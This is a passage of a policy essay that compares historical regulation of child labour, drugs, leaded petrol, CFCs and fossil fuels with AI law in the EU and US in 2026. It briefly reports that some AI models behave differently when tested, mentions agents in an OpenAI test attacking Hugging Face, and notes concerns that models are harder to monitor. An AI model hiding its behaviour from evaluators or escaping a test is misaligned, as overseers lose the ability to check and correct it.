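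Opponents of a shorter working day predicted that it would ruin mill owners. The economist Nassau Senior argued in 1837 that a mill earned its entire net profit in the last hour of the day, so cutting an hour would eliminate the profit. He treated costs as fixed, although a mill that runs for fewer hours uses less cotton. British mills used about 250 million pounds of raw cotton in 1830 and nearly 590 million in 1850. Investment did not fall, although Lindblom's and Block's arguments suggest it would.

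Some employers eventually asked for regulation. Savage Minds' *AI Regulation and the Intelligence Curse* collects what Marx and Engels wrote about these employers. In *Capital*, Marx reports that owners who obeyed the 1833 Factory Act petitioned Parliament about the "immoral competition" of owners who broke it. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Wedgwood, asked for a law limiting children's working hours because none of them could afford to cut the hours alone. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries the following year.

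In an 1892 preface to *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, Engels wrote that the Ten Hours Act and similar reforms went against the spirit of free trade but were "quite as much in favour of the giant-capitalist" in his competition with smaller firms. Large employers, he added, also lost more from every strike. In his account, workers forced the early laws on hostile manufacturers, and the biggest firms supported them only later. With AI, some of the largest companies are asking for rules early, which gives legislators useful allies but also gives those companies more influence over the wording.

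Historians disagree about how much the Acts achieved. Under-13s fell from 13.4% of mill workers in 1835 to 4.7% in 1838, according to inspectors' returns that Tuttle takes from the historian S. J. Chapman. Inspectors began enforcing the 1833 Act between those years, so the law probably had some effect. But the share then rose again, to 10.4% in 1869. Fines were low and enforcement was loose, and the economic historian Clark Nardinelli concluded that the Acts worked like a small tax on employing children. Inspectors also had trouble working out children's ages. Civil registration of births in England and Wales began only in 1837, so surgeons often had to judge by appearance, and some parents lied.

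The official figures may also be too low. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) traces children from the records of two cotton businesses to the 1851 census and finds that the census missed a third of them. At one of the businesses, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire, 36 of the 406 workers were children on the part-time system. The paper concludes that neither the early Acts nor new machinery reduced children's factory work quickly or effectively. *Child labour in cotton factories during the Industrial Revolution* (You and Tertzakian, 2026) reports that nearly 60,000 children under 13 still worked in textile factories at mid-century.

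The Acts therefore did much more to change the conditions of child labour than to end it. A ten-year-old in a cotton mill could legally work 12 hours a day in 1820 but only six and a half in 1851. This is containment in Suleyman's weaker sense, and it took three decades, four major Acts and a paid inspectorate.

### Drug licensing after thalidomide

American drug law shows how the licensing that Suleyman proposes for AI could work. From 1938, a company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. The company could then start selling the drug unless the FDA objected in time.

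The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957. Doctors prescribed it as a sedative and for morning sickness, and roughly 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe malformations. In the United States, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly told Richardson-Merrell that its evidence was inadequate, and the drug never went on sale. The company had meanwhile given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called trials. The FDA later identified 17 affected births.

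Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly because of their prices, but his bill had stalled. The *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962, and by October Congress had unanimously passed a new law. It required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval for a drug and to show in well-controlled trials that the drug was effective. The law left out Kefauver's measures against high prices. This fits Culpepper's account of noisy and quiet politics, because the industry avoided price measures that fewer people were following while losing on the issue that had shocked the public.

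The FDA also reviewed about 3,400 drug products introduced between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of them ineffective. After the 1962 law passed, the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half, though drug companies stayed profitable. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that patients had lost more from the missing medicines than they had gained from the stricter rules. His critics replied that the decline had started before 1962 and that many of the missing drugs would have been of little use.

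A similar licence for AI would put the burden of proof on the developer, but trials would reveal less. Unlike drugs, some AI models behave differently when they are being tested. Trials can also miss rare problems. If a drug has a rare side effect, the first victims serve as a warning for everybody else, but a rare AI failure could harm millions of people at once.

### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead went on sale in the United States in 1923. It stopped "knocking", the premature burning of fuel in an engine, which made more powerful engines possible. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey owned the company that sold it, and the chemical company DuPont manufactured it. Ethanol also prevented knocking, but nobody could patent ethanol.

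People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1924 five workers died after lead exposure at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and several cities and states banned leaded gasoline. The producers suspended sales while the US Surgeon General appointed a committee. In 1926, after a study of a few months, the committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research. The industry paid for most of that research for about forty years.

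In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. His evidence helped the campaign against lead, but a change in car design broke up the coalition that supported leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 forced carmakers to clean up exhaust fumes, and they chose the catalytic converter, which lead ruins. General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol, now needed filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency required larger stations to do so from 1974, and separately began reducing the lead in other petrol to protect health.

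Officials in the Reagan administration considered relaxing these limits. Instead, in 1985, the EPA cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol by about 90%, after its economists calculated that the benefits would be several times the cost. Refiners had to report how much lead they used, and an inspector could test fuel from any pump. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 78%. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021, almost a century after the first sale.

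### The Montreal Protocol

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors researcher who had found that lead prevented engine knock, also helped develop CFCs in 1928. CFCs replaced the toxic gases in early refrigerators and were later used in spray cans, foam and solvents. Refrigerator makers never meant to damage the ozone layer, as Suleyman (2023) points out in *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution*.

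The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger in 1974. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

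American consumers soon began to avoid spray cans that contained CFCs, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them. Other propellants already existed. People then lost interest, and most Americans believed the problem had been solved, according to the journalist Paul Brodeur, quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*. One producer invested $10 million in a new plant, and Rowland felt that he was back at "Square One". Woodhouse similarly describes headlines about environmental threats shifting from month to month.

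In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which would have halved the use of CFCs by the end of the century. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and research aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements. Governments strengthened the treaty as the evidence improved. Rich countries agreed to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, with a fund to help the poorer countries pay for the change.

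Under the Montreal Protocol, each country reports its production and trade of CFCs. Members may not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave other countries a good reason to join, and all members of the United Nations now belong. Scientists can also check compliance by measuring CFCs in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. After the Chinese authorities took action, emissions fell again.

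World production of CFCs dropped from about a million tonnes in 1986 to almost nothing by 2010. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The EPA estimates that the treaty will prevent 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That figure comes from a model of a world without the treaty, so it is much less certain than the fall in production.

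### Reagan, Thatcher and DuPont

Two of the governments behind the treaty are the usual examples of neoliberalism in power, but neither supported the treaty from the start. Plans for wider American limits on CFCs lapsed after Ronald Reagan took office in 1981. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, then sued the EPA and obtained a deadline for a decision. In 1987 newspapers reported that Reagan's interior secretary favored hats and sunglasses as protection instead of a treaty. The State Department and the EPA wanted deep cuts in CFCs, and the president's economic advisers supported them because the expected benefits far exceeded the costs. Reagan agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0.

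Margaret Thatcher's government resisted large cuts in CFC production in 1987, partly to protect the British producer ICI. She changed course in 1988, and her government hosted the 1990 meeting at which countries decided to end production. Market doctrine may have delayed action on the ozone layer by several years, but governments were able to act without changing that doctrine first.

The EPA's cost calculation, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reproduces in "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007), helps to explain why. The EPA expected the treaty to cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits over the following decades. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. On these figures, the country did not need to rely on others making cuts too, so it did not face a collective-action problem.

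A more cynical explanation is that DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, wanted the treaty. In "There's Money in the Air" (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that DuPont used regulation to move from a cheap commodity to more profitable substitutes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose DuPont sells 25 units of CFCs a year at a profit of 1 each. After a ban, it sells 12 units of a patented substitute at a profit of 3 each and spends 8 a year on research. Its profit rises from 25 to 28, while a small rival without a patent loses its whole business. Without a ban, DuPont could not make this switch, because customers would keep buying the cheaper CFCs from other companies.

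The timing only partly fits this explanation. DuPont spent years disputing the science and largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1981, when regulation seemed unlikely. It endorsed international limits in 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole and with the EPA's deadline approaching. In March 1988 it still told a group of senators that it saw no need to stop production, but it changed its mind about three weeks later, after a new scientific review. Investing in substitutes was also risky. Many electronics firms switched to cleaning with water, and many makers of sprays and foam switched to hydrocarbons, so DuPont earned nothing from a large part of the change.

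DuPont's commercial interest probably explains why opposition collapsed so quickly after 1986, but scientists, campaigners and officials had created the threat of regulation while DuPont was still resisting it.

### Fossil fuels

Coal, oil and gas companies, and the states that own many of them, have had much more to lose. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Exxon's own scientists made similar forecasts around that time, but the company spent years publicly casting doubt on the science. Researchers, environmental groups and low-lying countries pressed for limits. Governments agreed to a framework treaty in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, which allows each country to set its own target. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose from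 about 22 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2023.

*The Eco-Illogical Cycle and Climate Change* places DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs in a recurring pattern and applies it to the climate. The early stages look alike, with warnings, disputes over the science and complaints about cost. The later stages need not follow, because fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, while CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. Sunstein cites an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it only $12 billion in benefits. Such estimates depend heavily on how economists value harm to later generations, but they help explain why the Senate treated Kyoto so differently from the Montreal Protocol on CFCs.

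CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases as well as a threat to ozone, as Russell-Jones noted in a 1989 *Lancet* editorial. The Montreal Protocol has therefore also slowed global warming, although its negotiators were mainly worried about ozone.

Climate policy has worked better where alternatives have become cheap. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, and its emissions within its borders are about half what they were in 1990.

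### Which conditions mattered?

| Case | Who profited | Who pressed for limits | Time taken | Substitute | How authorities checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory Acts | Mill owners | Workers, Tory and evangelical reformers, later some large employers | 28 years from the 1819 Act to the Ten Hours Act | Older workers and shorter shifts | Four inspectors at first; small fines | Under-13s fell from 13.4% to 4.7% of mill workers, then rose to 10.4%; their legal day fell from 12 hours to 6.5 |
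| Drug licensing | Drug companies | Kefauver, FDA staff, a shocked public | Under a year from thalidomide's withdrawal in Germany to the new law | Other medicines | Trials and approval before sale | About 1,050 older products judged ineffective; far fewer new drugs |
| Leaded petrol | General Motors, Standard Oil, DuPont | Scientists and campaigners; later carmakers needed unleaded fuel | About 60 years from the 1924 deaths to the 90% cut | Ethanol from the start, better refining later | Refinery reports and fuel samples | Blood lead down 78% in the United States |
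| CFCs | DuPont, ICI and other producers | Scientists, campaigners, US officials | 13 years from the first warning to the treaty | Available for sprays; mostly developed later for other uses | National reports, trade limits, air measurements | From about a million tonnes a year to almost none |
| Fossil fuels | Energy companies and producer states | Scientists, campaigners, vulnerable countries | No effective global limit more than 40 years after the 1979 estimate | Increasingly cheap since the 2010s | National reports, with few penalties | Emissions up by about two thirds since 1990 |

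These cases fit Suleyman's rule about foundational technologies better than one might expect. Textile machines, medicines, cars and refrigerators all spread across the world. Governments then removed an ingredient or changed a practice but left the useful product in place. This is much harder with fossil fuels, because burning them produces both the energy and the harm.

The cost of a limit relative to its benefits seems to have affected its success more than good evidence or market doctrine did, which is roughly what Lindblom's theory predicts. Governments knew at least as much about global warming in the 1990s as they had known about ozone in 1987, and Thatcher, a believer in free markets, called for action on both.

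Changes within a single case are more informative than comparisons between industries. The British textile industry was much the same in 1835 as in 1838, but by 1838 inspectors were enforcing the law. The case against leaded petrol had been growing for years before the catalytic converter gave carmakers a reason to oppose the fuel. DuPont stopped researching CFC substitutes when regulation looked unlikely and resumed when it looked likely. This last example suggests that regulation can lead to substitutes, so a government that waits for a substitute before regulating may wait far too long.

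Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. A few companies build the most capable systems, just as a few made most CFCs, and some of the AI companies say they would accept binding rules. Whether AI meets the other conditions depends on the type of regulation. Outside audits and tests before release, like drug licensing, add cost and delay but leave the product on the market. A limit on model capability is closer to a limit on fossil fuels, because the abilities that make a model dangerous may be the same ones customers pay for. Suleyman favors narrower systems as a way to separate the dangerous abilities from the valuable ones, but nobody has yet shown that customers would accept such systems as a substitute.

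Checking compliance would also be harder with AI. An inspector could count the children in a mill or test a sample of petrol, and illegal CFCs leave traces in the atmosphere. Large data centres are easy to find, but an inspector cannot tell from outside what their models can do. Savage Minds adds that the risks from AI are more dispersed, more uncertain and less confined to one country than those in the mills. The article also points out that mill owners needed their workers, who could strike. If AI replaces much human labour, the public might lose some of the power that helped to win the Factory Acts.

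These five cases are well known and were not chosen at random, so we can't use them to estimate how often containment succeeds. Including asbestos would have made the record look worse, because Britain began regulating dust in asbestos factories in 1931 but did not ban the last common type until 1999. A random sample would also have to include products that companies abandoned early, which historians rarely hear of.

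Most of these laws also came after people had been visibly harmed, such as when children were injured, babies were born malformed or workers were poisoned. The ozone treaty came closest to prevention, but scientists had already found a hole in the ozone layer by then. Learning from harm works if the first accident is small enough to recover from. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an accident of that kind, and it gave legislators a warning.

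## What has AI law achieved so far?

The attack on Hugging Face happened about three weeks before European regulators could punish anyone for something like it. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026. By December 2026, several American states also had laws on frontier AI, while the federal government relied mostly on promises.

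These laws are easiest to compare by what they let officials force a developer to do, which might be to disclose information, submit a model to a test or an outside audit, delay a release, withdraw a product or pay a fine. Many of the new laws compel disclosure, but very few let anyone stop a release.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm. These include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

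The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, and its powers increase in steps:

1. It asks the developer for documents and explanations.
2. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself.
3. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it.
4. It can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it.

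*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. If it earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, that fine would equal about eight weeks of European sales, so a longer withdrawal from the EU market would cost it more in lost sales than the largest possible fine.

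These powers are serious but weaker than American drug licensing. An AI developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, and officials then have to find a reason to intervene. The strongest orders also concern products on the market, so they would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were running in one of OpenAI's own tests.

So far the Commission has mostly asked companies for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of recipients. Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, security and outside evaluation. The AI Office also asked more than 30 other companies, which had not published summaries of their training data, to explain how they were complying.

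The AI Office's first requests for information were titled "Simple request for information", according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), although Mondaq calls such requests legally binding. A company doesn't have to answer a simple request about an AI system, as opposed to a model, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. The AI Office may have started gently on purpose, since a Commission official had promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers, as Soares (2026) reported in July in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

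*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many safety incidents they had had, whether any affected the EU and what they had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That month several campaign groups, joined by Stuart Russell and other researchers, urged EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, withdrawals. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations.

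Draft rules from October would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five years, up to a maximum of ten (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*), so a company could not escape a fine by dragging out an investigation. But a fine imposed years after a dangerous release would do nothing to contain the model.

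Many developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, but the underlying duties still apply to it, which shows why a statute is worth having.

In July 2026, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed another part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the deadline moved by a year to 2 August 2028. The amendment didn't change the duties for frontier models, so it matters for containment mainly because it shows that legislators can move a deadline when companies complain. It also banned AI systems that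 produce sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Manipulated images of this kind had caused a scandal on X in January. The outcome fits Culpepper's account of quiet and noisy politics, because few voters follow compliance dates.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect employees who warn of serious risks. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation of the law, which includes failing to follow that framework.

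New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a rewrite, based largely on California's law, that dropped the ban. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $3 million about every half hour. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours.

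Illinois went further in one respect with SB 315. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) singles out Illinois as the state that requires safety audits, in addition to the safety plans and incident reports that have become common in state laws. This makes Suleyman's second step binding law in at least one place. An audit can embarrass a company or provide evidence for a lawsuit, but it doesn't stop a release unless someone has the authority to act on the result.

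### Attempts to override the states

Supporters of a single national standard argue that 50 sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones. They have tried several times to stop the states from regulating AI. Senators rejected a broad override by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Supporters also failed to attach an override to the 2026 defence bill, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026).

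In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to sue states over "burdensome" AI laws and threatened to withhold some of those states' broadband funding. But only Congress can override state law, and none of the administration's later efforts has become a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists these efforts, including a legislative framework in March and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission in July.

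Legal pressure may still have affected Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the Act, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill in Congress that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In return, large developers would have had to admit licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation left uncorrected for a year could therefore cost $365 million, far more than under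 any of the state laws.

Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the three areas in which California, New York and Illinois have legislated. Since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan has been rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

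A national minimum would help containment more than a freeze on state laws, because states could still respond to dangers that Congress had not foreseen. Neither is likely to pass soon. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a conference on 1 December, a Utah legislator and the head of EPIC both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year, and an industry representative questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

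### The White House accord

In place of a law, the federal government has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems
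- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditor's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and largely decide what the auditor examines. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that nobody can formally enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

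The AI accord has become more specific since October. Officials and companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Deadlines make broken promises easier to notice, which is useful even without a penalty.

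Existing law could help enforce the accord a little. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has opened an investigation of several AI developers. A company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would be taking a legal risk. But companies that cooperate also face antitrust risks. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged agreements to slow AI development. The accord does not solve this problem, which Amodei had worried about in his September essay.

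### How Washington took two models offline

The most drastic government action against frontier AI in 2026 did not rely on any AI law. In May, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks, the Trump administration considered requiring government clearance for some models. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that one of Trump's economic advisers compared the idea to the FDA's review of drugs. The White House followed with an executive order on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which instead invited companies to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. One clause states that the section on this early access does not authorise a mandatory licence.

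Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Another company had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the government was exaggerating the flaw but complied. It could not reliably tell users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everybody, as Tech Policy Press explains. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) adds that OpenAI limited the launch of its next models to a few trusted partners after a similar request.

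This episode is evidence that a government will sometimes impose a costly limit on a profitable industry during a boom. An administration that had just praised itself for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI took two leading products off the market within days of their launch. The Commerce Secretary then said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" one of the products, which sounds much like licensing.

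The Anthropic order is a poor model for regulation, though. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export control law as the likely legal basis and mentions speculation that the administration singled out Anthropic after an earlier dispute. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog casts doubt on whether the export rules cover the models at all. The Commerce Department has itself said that potential access to controlled technology is not the same as releasing it. A company that receives such an order cannot know in advance which standard it has to meet, and the public cannot judge whether the danger was real.

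### The United Kingdom

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. By the autumn of 2026 the government had still not introduced a frontier AI bill. The institute has considerable expertise, but it depends on companies to give it access and cannot block a release. The EU, by contrast, has strong legal powers, but its regulator is still learning how to test the claims it receives.

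Across the EU and the United States, a regulator can now compel the following:

| Power | Where the law provides it |
|---|---|
| Disclose | EU and California; New York from January 2027 |
| Test | EU |
| Audit | Illinois |
| Delay or withdraw | EU; the US government in individual cases, on a doubtful legal basis |
| Pay | EU, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; California, up to $1 million per violation; New York from 2027, up to $1 million and then $3 million |

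### Regulatory markets

Governments without enough experts could license private companies to do some of the regulating. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this in "Regulatory Markets for AI Safety" (2019). Their scheme has four parts:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve it.
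3. Every developer has to hire one of the licensed regulators and obey its rules.
4. The government checks the results and removes the licence of any regulator that fails.

This is the easiest of the proposals for binding rules to reconcile with neoliberal market doctrine. It largely avoids Hayek's objection to planning, because officials don't have to know how to test a model. Private regulators would compete to find cheaper and more accurate tests, and could pay experts more than a government agency does. Elected officials would still decide how much risk the public should bear.

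The weak point is that the developer chooses its regulator. Suppose a developer loses $10 million for each day a release is delayed. A strict regulator needs 60 days for its tests and a lenient one needs 10, so the developer saves $500 million by choosing the lenient one. If the usual fee is $5 million, the strict regulator could not win the client even by waiving its fee. Competition would then reward leniency much more than good testing.

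Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent this by removing bad regulators' licences. That can work when accidents are frequent enough to compare. In their own example, the security of commercial drones, a government could compare how often different companies' drones crash. Bad regulators are much harder to identify when the disasters are rare. If the lenient regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and the strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance, the lenient regulator still has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, compared with 99% for the strict one. The government would have to assess the regulators' tests directly, for example by planting faults in models and seeing which regulators found them. It would then need many of the experts that the scheme was supposed to let it do without.

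A different way of hiring auditors could reduce the problem. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested one in Gujarat, India, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors. In "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), they found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. Repeating a pollution measurement is easier than repeating a test for deception in an AI model, but a government could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way.

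California's SB 813 began as a version of regulatory markets. An early draft would have let private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The law Newsom signed in September 2026 keeps the licensing of private experts but drops most of the rest. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the state will recognise "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise in AI risks. A companion law, AB 1405, requires all auditors who check compliance with California's AI laws to register from 2029. They may not have a financial interest that would impair their judgement, or audit work they were responsible for at the company in the previous 12 months.

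Developers do not currently have to hire one of these auditors, although CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes one of the legislators behind the laws as saying that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". The main incentive to hire one is that a court may consider an audit if somebody sues over harm caused by a model, but the audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The state also does not set a required outcome, such as a maximum level of risk. The auditors check compliance with state law, which under SB 53 partly means checking whether a company follows rules it wrote for itself.

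Newsom seems to have thought the laws were too weak. Nine days after signing them, he brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked for recommendations on placing auditors inside frontier laboratories and on an off switch that the government could verify, both due by 16 November. Legislators in Utah are considering compulsory audits too. Keith reports that they are looking for a way to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, the problem the researchers in Gujarat tackled.

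### How many of the ten steps are law?

Six of Suleyman's ten steps have at least some binding law, counting rules that apply in only a single state. Two have only voluntary commitments or talks, and the remaining two have nothing. The six also lack some of their most demanding measures. No law in the EU or the United States makes developers spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety, requires a licence for the most capable models or taxes automation to pay for retraining.

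AI law has done better than people who want market doctrine to change first would have predicted. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all passed binding rules while private companies kept their profits and governments kept competing for investment. The three states did so even though the US president wanted them to stop.

The content of the laws is less encouraging for supporters of reform within the structure. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, chose disclosure and voluntary audits. Illinois, where no leading developer is based, requires audits. The EU has the strongest powers and only one well-known developer of its own, Mistral, so it would lose fewer jobs and less tax revenue if it withdrew a model. Structural dependence predicts this pattern. But the EU's long tradition of regulating products before anyone has proved harm would also produce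 the same result, and three or four governments are too few to separate the explanations.

The Commission has not yet used the strongest general power over frontier AI, which is to order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. Using it would provide a much better test, especially if the developer and the American government objected.

| Step | Status in December 2026 | What exists |
|---|---|---|
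| 1. Technical safety | Binding in part | Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks in the EU |
| 2. Audits | Binding in part | Compulsory in Illinois, voluntary in California, promised in the White House accord |
| 3. Choke points | Binding in part | US controls on chip exports, which aim to slow rivals more than American developers |
| 4. Makers | Binding in part | California protects employees who report serious risks, but no company has to hire critics |
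| 5. Businesses | Promises only | Some developers have chosen to become public benefit corporations |
| 6. Government | Binding in part | Incident reports and the EU's AI Office, but no licences or new taxes on capital |
| 7. Alliances | Talks only | No treaty limits frontier AI |
| 8. Culture | Binding in part | Developers must report serious incidents to the authorities in the EU and California |
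| 9. Movements | Nothing | No law gives citizens' movements a role in decisions about frontier AI |
| 10. Coherence | Nothing | Federal and state governments in the United States are still fighting over who may regulate |

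## Is rivalry between states a greater obstacle than the market?

An auditor in Illinois or an official in Brussels cannot stop a laboratory in Hangzhou from training a dangerous model, so governments worry that strict rules at home will give the lead to a rival abroad. Some writers think this worry is a greater obstacle to containment than governments' beliefs about markets. If they are right, a country could give up neoliberalism and still face the same competition.

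### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks this is because of luck rather than wise policy.

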